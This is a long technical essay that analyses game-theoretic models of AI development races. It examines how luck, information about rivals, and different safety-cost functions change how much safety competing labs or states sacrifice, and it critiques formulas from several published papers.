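*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum analysis based partly on joint work with Nuño Sempere, isolates the problem in a simple model. Two players have equal resources and divide them between safety and capabilities. Whoever spends more on capabilities wins, and the winner's AI is more likely to turn out well if the winner spent more on safety. A player who is just behind can overtake by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capabilities. The player's payoff then jumps,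 while the AI becomes only very slightly less safe. This gain always outweighs the lost safety, even if the player would much prefer a rival's success to a disaster.

The analysis then replaces the cliff with a slope, so that spending a little more on capabilities makes winning a little more likely. A player should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

(relative fall in own safety) / (relative rise in chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

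In the terms of the 2013 model, the right-hand side is 1 − (1 − e) × (rival's s)/(own s).

Suppose two teams are equally safe and enmity is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If a cut makes a team's AI 1% less likely to work and its victory 4% more likely, the left-hand side is 0.25 and the cut is worthwhile. If victory becomes only 1% more likely, the left-hand side is 1 and the cut is not worthwhile. With a cliff, the smallest cut doubles an equal team's chance of winning, so the left-hand side is practically zero and any enmity justifies the cut.

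The inequality also depends on the rival's safety level. If a team has a safety level of 0.4, its rival has 0.9 and enmity is 0.5, losing is worth 0.45 to the team and winning only 0.4. The team should take more precautions even though this makes it more likely to lose.

A reckless rival has the opposite effect. In the analysis, a team would win with probability p if it kept all its precautions, and half the time if it copied its rival's. A commenter corrected a mistake in the original solution. If the team doesn't mind who wins, it should cut its safety until it wins a quarter of the time, provided p is less than a quarter.

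For example, suppose the rival's safety level is fixed at 0.1, and the careful team has a safety level of 0.9 but wins only 10% of the time. The chance of a safe AI is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the careful team drops to 0.6, it wins 25% of the time and the chance rises to 22.5%. The careful team can therefore make a safe AI more likely by lowering its own safety level. But this calculation holds the rival's safety level fixed, and a team that wants to race has a reason to exaggerate how reckless its rival is.

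Rohin Shah, who summarised the analysis in his Alignment Newsletter, found the cliff a more satisfying explanation of the 2013 results about information. Anything that smooths the cliff should make teams safer, and ignorance of capabilities does this. He thought real races mostly have no cliff, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that letting teams know slightly more about each other was probably not a problem.

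### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager test this idea while keeping the subtraction. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published their article online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. In their two-state version, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead)),

where the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Economists call this a logistic contest success function.

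If m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 4 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, a state with any lead becomes certain to win, and the race becomes the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when they are developing a new version of an existing technology. In the 2022 draft, they write that a lead in AI is likely to be decisive if developers can build a transformative system by using more computing power with known algorithms, but that luck matters more if developers don't know which algorithm they need.

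In a forum summary of the article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example of luck from the first nuclear programmes. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists were behind, but they had already discovered that graphite would work and failed to apply the discovery.

### Close rivals in a race with luck

Luck changes the race most when two states know that they are equally capable, and so would take no precautions without it. Suppose m is finite and both have chosen s. If one state cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises from a half by about mε/4. Each extra win is worth e × s, as before, and the cut costs ε/2 because the state would have won half the time anyway. The two balance when

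(m/4) × e × s = 1/2, so s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 1, the states choose full safety when m is 2, a safety level of 0.5 when m is 4, and 0.1 when m is 20. The race to the bottom still happens, but it stops at a safety level that depends on how much a small lead is worth.

When one state is ahead, luck changes the behaviour of both. Take the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5. Solving the equilibrium conditions in the draft's appendix gives the following results with luck:

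| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Leader wins | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| No luck | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

At m = 10, both states take more precautions than they would without luck, and the extra care outweighs the danger that the less careful runner-up will win. At m = 20 it doesn't, because the leader has to be slightly less careful than in a race without luck, and the runner-up still wins a fifth of the time.

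This explains a small irregularity in the article's results. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk usually rises with decisiveness, but in their simulations of public information it rises sharply at first and then declines slightly once m is above about 20.

### States that know less

When neither state knows any capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), as in 2013, divided by F(μ) − F(0), up to a maximum of 1. F(c) is the probability that a state's capability, plus its luck relative to its rival's, is below c. Working out F for capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and μ gives

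F(μ) − F(0) = 2 ln cosh(mμ/2) / (mμ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and cosh the hyperbolic cosine. For large m, ln cosh(mμ/2) is approximately mμ/2, so the expression approaches 1 and the formula returns the 2013 result, μ/(2e). If μ is very small, the states are practically equal, and the formula gives 2/(me), as it should.

Luck also makes the range of capabilities less important. At an enmity of 1, states without information choose these safety levels:

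| Decisiveness (m) | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| No luck | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Without luck, a tenfold increase in μ makes the states ten times as safe. At m = 4 it makes them only 1.5 times as safe, because luck already stops a small cut in safety from winning many races. Steering research towards approaches where recklessness gains little would therefore matter most in decisive races.

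For states that know only their own capability, the article gives a more complicated rule. A state with capability x chooses

s(x) = ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ,

again up to a maximum of 1, where the integral covers every value of c below x. Without luck, F(c) is c/μ and the rule becomes x/(1 + e), the same as in 2013.

### Whether luck makes openness safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues use these results to qualify the claim that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, risk is lowest with no information at almost every level of decisiveness (m). Private information is the most dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is the most dangerous above 6. They conclude that governments should encourage states to reveal their capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and that secrecy is safer only near the end, when small leads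 matter more.

They explain the reversal by how quickly states respond to luck. Under public information, when two rivals have almost equal scores, a little luck greatly reduces what either can gain from a small cut in safety, so both soon become more careful. Under private information, the stronger state is usually further ahead, and luck at first changes its chances very little. Weak states also can't be sure that they are too far behind to catch up, so they keep taking risks.

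The explanation is plausible, but the formula for private information seems to be wrong whenever luck plays a part. If every state has the same capability, there is nothing to know, so all three information conditions should give the same safety level. At an enmity of 1, that level is 2/m under no information and public information, but the private formula gives 2 ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m. At m = 4, the private formula gives 0.35 instead of 0.5.

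The proof in the 2022 draft suggests the reason. It adds luck to a rival's capability and calculates the rival's safety level from the total, as if a lucky state had known about its luck and taken more precautions. But in the race, states choose their safety levels before luck affects the outcome.

The correct condition compares the cost and gain of a small cut across all the rivals a state might face. If P is its chance of beating a given rival, it stops cutting when

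average of P = m × average of [s − (1 − e) × rival's s] × P × (1 − P).

This has no simple solution, but one can find the safety rule numerically by trying a rule, working out each state's best response, and repeating until the rule stops changing. The table compares the results with the published formula, using the article's example. The risks with luck are rounded estimates that do not appear in the article.

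| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved numerically | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The published formula reproduces the reversal, since private information is riskier than public at m = 3 and about as risky at m = 6. The numerical solution does not reproduce it, since private information is safer than public at both levels and the two are equally dangerous only when luck disappears. In this example, luck makes public information more dangerous than private, which is the opposite of the article's conclusion.

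One example can't establish which condition is safer in general. But in an approximate solution for races where all capabilities are close together and luck matters, private information is also slightly safer at any enmity between 0 and 1. This model therefore gives little support to the claim that openness is safer in uncertain races.

Luck reduces the risk in all three conditions, and this result doesn't depend on the faulty formula. Shah was right that removing the cliff makes races safer. That doesn't mean revealing capabilities is harmless, because in this example close rivals still cut safety more when capabilities are public than when they are secret.

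### Beliefs about decisiveness

States choose their safety levels according to how decisive they think the race is. Two equal states with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.1 if they both believe m is 20. If m is really 4, they have accepted a 90% risk of disaster when a correct belief would have led to a 50% risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous.

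They use the atomic bomb to illustrate a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb, ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. Spending rose rapidly and reached 0.4% of American economic output in 1944. Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed this to be improbable, and the project went ahead with its first test in 1945, though some worry remained until after it.

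This history fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Physicists could become certain that a bomb was possible without learning that a small lead would decide who built it first. The United States also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry. Publishing results on fission is a poor measure of caution, since it helped rival programmes.

More recently, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in their forum summary that leading AI laboratories publish their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts for close rivals. Luck, low enmity, or customers who insist on some safety could explain this. Safety spending also does not show how much risk remains.

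### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A losing state may run dangerous tests before the race ends, or finish its own AI soon afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a version of the model in which both states' safety levels count, with a weight of γ (gamma) on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. γ ranges from 1, as in the 2013 model, down to 0.5, where both states count equally. The 2022 draft suggests that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly discovered the crucial algorithm and the others could copy its safe version. γ would be lower if AI improved gradually, because the losers would also have powerful systems by the end.

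With no information, the earlier formula gains a factor of γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). Suppose μ is 0.5 and there is no luck. Sharing responsibility equally then lowers each state's safety level from 0.25 to 0.125 at an enmity of 1, and from 0.5 to 0.375 at an enmity of 0.5. The level falls by 0.125 in both cases, which is half of the original level at the higher enmity and a quarter at the lower.

The problem resembles carbon emissions, where a country pays the full cost of its cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. Under private information, there is also an opposite effect. A weak state that doesn't completely begrudge its rival's success has a new reason to be careful, because its precautions now matter even if it loses. Moderately strong states then become the most reckless, and they win more often than weak ones.

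In simulations with μ = 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and m set to 5 or 10, total risk rises in all three information conditions as the loser's share of responsibility increases. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable developers, for example by encouraging them to share safety knowledge.

The weighted average probably understates the risk. If both states are equally careful, overall safety is the same for every γ, so a second dangerous project adds no risk unless it changes how careful the states are. A second project does add risk in the main model of Jensen and colleagues, where each project can cause a disaster independently.

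### A choice between racing and pausing

In their 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues add the same kind of luck to the choice between pausing (a safety level of 1) and racing (0.85). They measure the luck by σ (sigma), which is 1/m, where m is decisiveness. Their main value of σ is 0.1, so m is 10. One state has a fixed lead in capability, Δ, and both states know its size.

W is again the advantage of winning over losing, and C the cost of a disaster. Whether a state pauses depends on what its rival does. Let P be its chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a racing state. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. If the rival is pausing, a state also pauses when

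C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

If the rival is racing, it pauses when

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Applying both conditions to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds, two for each. Both of the laggard's thresholds are higher than the leader's, because the laggard is more likely to lose and so has more to gain from extra speed.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each state will do whatever the other does, so the result depends on what they expect of each other. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

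If the states are equally capable, P is 0.5 and both have the same two thresholds. The following values come from the formulas, using the combinations of W and σ that the preprint illustrates:

| Advantage of winning (W) | Luck (σ) | Mutual pausing is stable if C is at least | Mutual racing is stable if C is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.90 |

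In the first row, equal states race if C is below 1.59 and pause if it is above 8.86. Between these values they are in the Trust world, where either outcome can last. A disaster five times as bad as a safe win is good would therefore be bad enough to sustain a pause, but not to end a race already under way. More luck or a smaller advantage from winning lowers both thresholds.

Without luck, equal states could never escape a mutual race through fear alone. A state that paused by itself would certainly lose to a rival with a safety level of 0.85, so it would give up its chance of winning without making the world any safer. Luck gives a paused state some chance of winning.

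Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligent AI is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, even when both pause. A "moratorium" in the model is therefore a slower way of building a perfectly safe AI, which makes pausing much more attractive than a ban that nobody expects to end would be.

### Whether a very costly disaster changes the race

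Roussel and colleagues say they find the Trust and Subversion worlds because they give states two options instead of a continuous range and allow a disaster to cost more than 1. Only the first change is needed, because all four thresholds depend on W and C only through the ratio e = W/(1 + C), which is enmity on the 2013 scale. For equal states with σ = 0.1, mutual pausing is stable when enmity is at most 0.39, and mutual racing is stable when it is at least 0.10.

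The Trust world therefore doesn't require a high C. Suppose C is 0, so a disaster causes no loss beyond the prize, and W is 0.3. Enmity is then 0.3. When both states pause, each gets 0.85 and would get 0.82 by racing alone. When both race, each gets 0.72 and would get 0.67 by pausing alone. Neither state would gain by changing its choice alone in either situation.

The Subversion world can also appear when C is 0. Suppose W is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard races unless C is at least 3.93. The laggard wins 18% of the time, and its AI then has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, so the overall risk is only 2.7%.

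This figure is low because the preprint allows states only two safety levels. If the same two states could choose any safety level, the leader would choose 0.35 and the laggard 0.14, and the risk would be 71%. Racing looks fairly safe in the preprint because a racing state can't reduce its safety below 0.85.

The restriction also creates the Trust world. If equal states can choose any safety level, both choose 2/(me), which at m = 10 means full safety once enmity is 0.2 or lower. With W at 1, this requires C to be at least 4. For C between 1.59 and 4, the preprint's mutual pause lasts only because neither state can lower its safety slightly. If they could, each would gain by going from 1 to 0.99, and the pause would gradually break down. For C between 4 and 8.86, the mutual race lasts only because neither state can raise its safety slightly.

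Roussel and colleagues defend using only two options on the grounds that governments make broad decisions to pause or continue. They expect that a third option, developing AI with more precautions, might be rational in some circumstances. The two-option model suits a moratorium whose inspectors would catch even minor cheating, but it fits badly if a state can announce a pause and secretly continue some of the work.

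The preprint also argues that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. It cites a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence shows concern but doesn't measure how bad governments think a disaster would be compared with losing the race, which is what C and W represent.

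Public concern may also reflect a belief that disaster is more likely, rather than worse. In this model, that belief can make a pause easier to sustain but a mutual race harder to end. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 could sustain a pause at a C of 0.58 instead of 1.59. But a mutual race would remain stable until C reached 21, compared with 8.86 before, because the model subtracts safety from capability, so the added risk also increases speed.

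## What changes when the subtraction is replaced

Adding luck changes how often the higher score wins but leaves the score at c − s. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax several of the 2013 assumptions but keep the subtraction, writing that safety lowers performance "in a linear fashion". The calculations below, which are not in the 2013 paper, change only how safety enters the score. They keep the 2013 payoffs, the uniform capabilities between 0 and μ, and the rule that the top score always wins.

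There are three replacements. The table shows how much of its score a team gives up for each level of safety.

| Score | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c − s (2013) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| c − s² | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| c + ln(1 − s) | 0.69 | 2.3 | no limit |
| c(1 − s) | half of c | 90% of c | all of c |

### Cheap first precautions and expensive last ones

If a team's score is c − s², raising safety from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score by 0.01, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers the score by 0.19. Jensen and colleagues' example, in which doubling safety takes four times the computing power, fits the same squared relationship.

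Start with teams that know no capabilities. A team that cuts its safety from s to s − ε now raises its score by about 2sε, where the 2013 score would have risen by ε. Its chance of winning therefore rises by 2sε/μ. Each extra win is still worth e × s, and the cut still costs ε/n, so the team stops cutting when

2es²/μ = 1/n, so s = √(μ/(2en)),

up to a maximum of 1.

μ, enmity and the number of teams affect safety in the same directions as before, but less strongly. Doubling μ raises safety by 41% instead of 100%. Doubling enmity lowers it by 29% instead of 50%, and going from two teams to ten lowers it by 55% instead of 80%.

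Full safety becomes harder to reach, although precautions never set a team back more than they did in the 2013 model. The teams choose full safety only when μ is at least 2en, twice the old requirement, because the last precautions, which a fully safe team is tempted to drop, set it back twice as much. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the disaster risk is 29%, compared with zero under the subtraction. Very dangerous races become safer, though. If μ is only 0.1, the risk is 78% instead of 90%, because the teams keep the precautions that barely set them back.

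Under public information, the runner-up stops competing when the safety level it would need in order to win is only 1 − e times the leader's. With a capability gap of Δ, this happens when

s² − Δ = (1 − e)²s², so s = √(Δ/(e(2 − e))).

At an enmity of 1, this is √Δ, so a leader with a lead of 0.01 chooses a safety level of 0.1, instead of 0.01 as in the original model.

For teams that know only their own capability, suppose that s² is proportional to c, so that s² = c/K. A rival that is more capable by 0.1 then has a score that is higher by 0.1 × (1 − 1/K), as in the 2013 derivation. The only new element is that a cut of ε raises the score by 2sε. With two teams, gain and cost are equal when

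2sε/(1 − 1/K) × es/μ = ε × c/μ.

Putting in s² = c/K gives K = 1 + 2e, and with n teams K = 2e(n − 1) + 1. At an enmity of 1 the rule is

s = √(c/(2n − 1)).

With two teams and both μ and enmity at 1, the winner's safety level averages 0.50 with no information, 0.46 with private information and 0.53 with public information, so having no information is no longer the safest case. The next table compares these results with those of the other forms, again for two teams and a μ of 1.

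| Score | e = 1: none | private | public | e = 0.5: none | private | public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c − s | 50% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| c − s² | 50% | 54% | 47% | 29% | 43% | 39% |
| c + ln(1 − s) | 67% | 74% | 74% | 50% | 66% | 61% |
| c(1 − s) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 39% |

The curve helps most under public information because the worst cases there are races with small leads, where the leader dropped nearly all safety under subtraction. Teams with no information already chose a safety level of 0.5. At that level, a small cut in safety raises the score by the same amount under both forms, so their choice doesn't change.

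The reversal occurs in fewer cases than the first three columns suggest. With two teams and a low μ, public information is safer than ignorance only if enmity is above about 0.86. With five teams, that threshold falls to about 0.64. At an enmity of 1, ignorance is again safest for two teams once μ passes about 2.15, and at a μ of 4 it removes the risk altogether. So under this curve, ignorance is still safest in most mild rivalries, but not in every race.

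Auctions offer an independent check on the ranking of private and public information, which at an enmity of 1 correspond to first-price and second-price auctions. With the 2013 score, a team's safety equals its surplus (c minus the score). With the squared cost, safety equals the square root of the surplus, so a team behaves like a risk-averse bidder and prefers a certain surplus of 0.2 to an even chance of 0.04 or 0.36.

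Matthews (1987) showed in *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* that a risk-averse bidder prefers a second-price auction to a first-price one if he becomes more willing to accept a given gamble as he gets richer. If his willingness stays the same, he is indifferent between them. A bidder who values a surplus by its square root does become more willing, and the race with public information is indeed safer, with a risk of 47% against 54%.

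### Perfect safety out of reach

In the second form, the penalty for safety is −ln(1 − s). Each tenfold reduction in the remaining risk adds 2.3 points, so the penalty is 2.3 at 90% safety, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%, which no team can bear. This matches the risk formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

A cut of ε now raises a team's score by ε/(1 − s), which is a great deal for a team that is almost perfectly safe. With no information, gain and cost are equal when

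es/(μ(1 − s)) = 1/n, so s = μ/(μ + en).

In the 2013 model, μ/(en) is the probability of avoiding a disaster, but here it is the odds of avoiding one, s/(1 − s). When μ/(en) is small, the two models give almost the same probability of avoiding a disaster. When it is 1, the 2013 model gives perfect safety, while this one gives an even chance. Jensen and colleagues also treat the output of safety work as odds, so in their model too a developer can approach perfect safety without reaching it.

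For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the disaster risk is 50% at a μ of 1, 33% at 2 and 9% at 10. With the subtraction, it is zero at all three values. A wider range of capability still makes the race safer, but the risk no longer falls to zero, as it did in the 2013 paper's most optimistic result.

The order of the information conditions survives. Under public information the leader's safety level is

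s = (1 − exp(−Δ))/(1 − (1 − e) × exp(−Δ)),

so no lead, however large, makes the leader fully safe. Under private information, balancing gain and cost gives

e(n − 1)s = c × (1 − s − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the solution is

s = 1 − (1 − exp(−c))/c,

so a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.37 and a team with a capability of 10 chooses 0.9.

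Ignorance is the safest condition at every level of enmity above zero. Whether private or public information is riskier depends on μ, much as it did in the 2013 model. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, private information is riskier at a μ of 1 (66% against 61%) and safer at a μ of 10 (about 11% against 13%). At an enmity of 1 the two are equally risky. This also agrees with Matthews, because a logarithmic cost makes a team act like a bidder whose attitude to risk never changes. Because safety no longer has a cap, the equality now holds for every μ, not only up to 1.

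The benefit of extra teams under private information disappears, because it depends on strong teams being perfectly safe. Under the subtraction, a team with a capability of 10 and an enmity of 0.5 would be fully safe against one rival or four. Under the logarithmic cost, it accepts a 5% risk against one rival and 18% against four. When μ is large, the overall risk is close to en/μ, so it rises in proportion to the number of teams. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two at any μ.

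The squared cost changes this result less, since strong teams can still reach full safety. Once μ is above K, the risk under private information is Kⁿ/((2n + 1)μⁿ). At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two when μ passes 7.1, compared with 3.8 in the 2013 model. At that crossover, the risk is only 1.6% for both team counts.

### Precautions that cost a share of capability

*To regulate or not* describes a race over a fixed number of development steps, in which developers who ignore safety work faster by a constant factor. If the factor is 1.5, a careful developer needs 30 rounds for work that takes a careless one 20, and 300 rounds for work that takes 200, so the delay grows with the size of the job. Similarly, with a score of c(1 − s), the loss from safety grows with capability. A team with a safety level of 0.5 loses 0.5 if its capability is 1, and 5 if its capability is 10.

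Suppose again that nobody knows any capability and that all n teams have chosen s. A team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes its best rival if its own capability is lower by less than ε/(1 − s) times the rival's. The best of n − 1 rivals has an average capability of μ(n − 1)/n, and the chance that the team falls into a gap of a given width is that width divided by μ. The two μ's cancel, so the chance of winning rises by

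ε(n − 1)/(n(1 − s)).

Each extra win is worth es, and the cut costs ε/n, so

e(n − 1)s = 1 − s, which gives s = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)).

The range of capability, μ, no longer affects the risk that teams accept. Two teams with an enmity of 1 accept a 50% risk whether μ is 0.1 or 1,000, because multiplying every capability by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so the same team wins.

Teams that know only their own capability all choose the same safety level, whatever that capability is. A strong team still loses more on average from cutting safety, but here the same cut also raises its score by more. When capabilities are uniformly distributed, the two effects cancel, so a team with a capability of 0.1 is as careful as one with 0.9. Adding teams also no longer has a benefit under private information, because each added team lowers everyone's safety and the winner's strength no longer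 makes it more careful.

With public information, what matters is the runner-up's capability as a share of the leader's, which we can call v. The runner-up gives up when

v × (1 − (1 − e)s) = 1 − s, so s = (1 − v)/(1 − (1 − e)v).

With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.36, close to the 0.4 of the 2013 model. If both capabilities are ten times as large, at 9 and 7, the leader's safety level is still 0.36, but the 2013 model's subtraction would make the leader fully safe.

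With n teams and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 1 − 1/n in all three information conditions, so information doesn't affect it. At lower enmity, public information is the most dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 33% with no information or private information and 39% with public information. Private information is never the most dangerous of the three, though it often is under the subtraction. The only finding about information from the 2013 paper that still holds, in a weaker form, is that having no information is at least as safe as having private or public information.

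Although μ is irrelevant to the race, it may still matter for safety work itself. Jensen and colleagues also let a developer's chance of winning depend on its share of total performance, so developers who all scale up by the same factor keep the same chances. The extra computing power can still change how safe their systems are. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, doubling the computing power for both raises the odds of safety by 19% when better performance makes safety only a little harder (θ = 0.5 in their notation) and lowers them by 16% when it makes safety much harder (θ = 1.5).

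### Why the form and the distribution belong together

The last two forms look quite different, one with a logarithm and the other with a product, but they use the same cost curve. The team with the highest c(1 − s) also has the highest logarithm of c(1 − s), which is

ln c + ln(1 − s).

Taking logarithms doesn't change any team's ranking, and the payoffs depend only on who wins and how safe the winner is. A race in which safety reduces capability proportionally is therefore equivalent to one in which capability is ln c and safety subtracts −ln(1 − s) from it.

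The difference between their results must then come from the distribution of capability. If c is uniform between 0 and μ, ln c has an upper limit of ln μ, and the density of teams falls exponentially with distance below that limit. Raising μ adds the same amount to every team's ln c, so the gaps between teams don't change and μ no longer matters.

The effect of μ comes back if capabilities are uniform on the logarithmic scale, so that a team is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. Suppose the strongest possible team is R times as capable as the weakest possible one. With no information, the formula for the second form applies directly, with ln R in place of μ:

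s = ln R/(ln R + en).

Two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 46% risk if R is 10 and a 22% risk if R is 1,000. The claim that inequality between teams makes a race safer still holds when safety reduces capability proportionally, provided that inequality is measured by ratios.

The 2013 score, c − s, can also be written as a product, since exp(c) × exp(−s) picks the same winner. With exp(c) as a team's speed, full safety leaves any team with 37% of its speed, and speeds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. At a μ of 1, the fastest possible team is 2.7 times as fast as the slowest. At a μ of 10, it is about 22,000 times as fast.

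Whether safety subtracts from capability therefore depends on the unit of capability, which Armstrong and colleagues don't specify. Their subtraction assumes that there is a unit in which a given precaution reduces every team's capability by the same amount, each extra point of safety causes the same reduction, and capabilities are uniformly distributed. Showing that the reduction is proportional in one unit doesn't by itself refute this, because all three conditions might hold in another. To defend the assumption, it isn't enough to find a unit in which the reductions are constant, since capabilities must also be uniformly distributed in that unit.

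*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* happens to illustrate how much the unit matters. It assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. If the lab halves the share it devotes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, its loss of research computing power is proportional: it has half as much at every moment. The same cut lengthens the most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 22.1. By the paper's formula, the next four halvings add about 4.5, 4.9, 5.2 and 5.4 months, and later ones approach a limit of six months each, so the delay comes closer to logarithmic as the cuts get larger. The example supports neither curve as a description of s, because the share of research a lab gives up is not the same as its chance of avoiding a catastrophe. But a race between labs that are months apart could call for a different score from a race between labs with different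 amounts of computing power, even if the labs were the same.

### Difference and ratio contests

Economists who study conflict faced this choice before anyone modelled an AI race. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compared two ways of calculating rivals' chances of winning from the resources they commit. In a ratio contest, the chances depend on the ratio of those resources, so 110 soldiers have the same advantage over 100 as 1,100 have over 1,000. In a difference contest, they depend on the numerical gap, so 110 soldiers have the same advantage over 100 as 1,010 have over 1,000.

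Ratio and difference contests have different equilibria. Hirshleifer shows that rivals in a ratio contest never both commit nothing. If they did, either could go from an even chance to certain victory by committing the smallest possible amount. In a difference contest, a small commitment brings only a small gain, so both rivals can end up committing nothing. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100 to each side, neither commits anything, and each has an expected gain of 50. In other cases, only one side commits anything. When one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first commits about 66 and the second nothing, but the second still has a 7% chance of winning.

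The proportional score rules out full safety by every team for the same reason Hirshleifer gave for ruling out peace. If every team were fully safe, every score would be zero, and the first team to drop a single precaution would win for certain. Under c − s, fully safe teams still differ in score, so a small cut in safety changes the winner only when the race is very close.

Hirshleifer's distinction between ratio and difference contests concerns how scores turn into chances of winning, so it does not carry over unchanged to the 2013 model, where the team with the higher score is certain to win. Hirshleifer notes that this rule is the limit of the ratio contest as its decisiveness grows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' difference contest has the same limit. Under this rule, the same team wins whether the two scores are compared by dividing or subtracting. The distinction still matters only for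 how each team combines its own capability and safety.

When luck plays a part, both choices matter. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions* that the usual ratio contest becomes the usual difference contest when effort is measured by its logarithm, so the conversion in the previous section still works. They also explain that a difference contest can arise when luck adds to a contestant's effort, and a ratio contest when luck multiplies it.

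Roussel and colleagues cite both works for their formula and choose the difference form. Their argument for a moratorium depends heavily on that choice.

If the two equal states in the preprint's main example, with W = 1 and a racing safety level of 0.85, had the score c(1 − s) and a ratio contest instead, a pausing state would score zero and always lose to one that races. If both paused, each would win half the time and expect 0.5. A state racing alone would always win and expect 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the cost of a disaster, so a mutual pause would be stable once C reached 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the preprint. But a state that stopped while its rival kept racing would lose without making the world any safer, so no cost of disaster would end a mutual race. In the preprint, any cost above 8.86 does. The preprint's conclusion that fear alone could make two racing states stop therefore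 holds only if a state that gives up all its speed might still win.

All of these forms treat capability itself as harmless and differ only in what developers give up for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead subtracts a safety threshold from the capability of the most advanced system, and the difference determines the danger but not who is ahead. A firm that advances exactly as fast as the threshold creates no risk, while one that has passed it continues to create risk even if it pauses. Changing units cannot convert this model into the 2013 one. A large lead helps the leader be careful in the 2013 model, but here it may mean only that the leader has gone further past the threshold.

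### Which results depend on the subtraction

The table marks each of the 2013 results as kept, weakened, reversed or lost under the three replacement scores. "Weakened" means the result keeps its direction but becomes smaller or needs stricter conditions. For the last two scores, effect sizes are measured in the odds of avoiding a disaster. Capabilities are uniform throughout, so the last column shows results for proportional costs combined with that assumption.

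| Result with the score c − s | c − s² | c + ln(1 − s) | c(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher μ lowers the risk | Weakened: safety grows with the square root of μ | Kept, though the risk never reaches zero | Lost: μ has no effect |
| More enmity raises the risk | Weakened: doubling enmity lowers safety by less | Kept | Kept |
| More teams raise the risk under no or public information | Weakened: extra teams lower safety by less | Kept | Kept |
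| At a high μ, more teams can lower the risk under private information | Weakened: it takes a higher μ | Lost | Lost |
| The race is safest when teams know nothing | Reversed if enmity is high and μ is low | Kept | Weakened: private information is equally safe |
| With no information, the risk is zero if μ is high enough | Weakened: μ must be twice as high | Lost | Lost |

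## Whether AI development fits the subtraction

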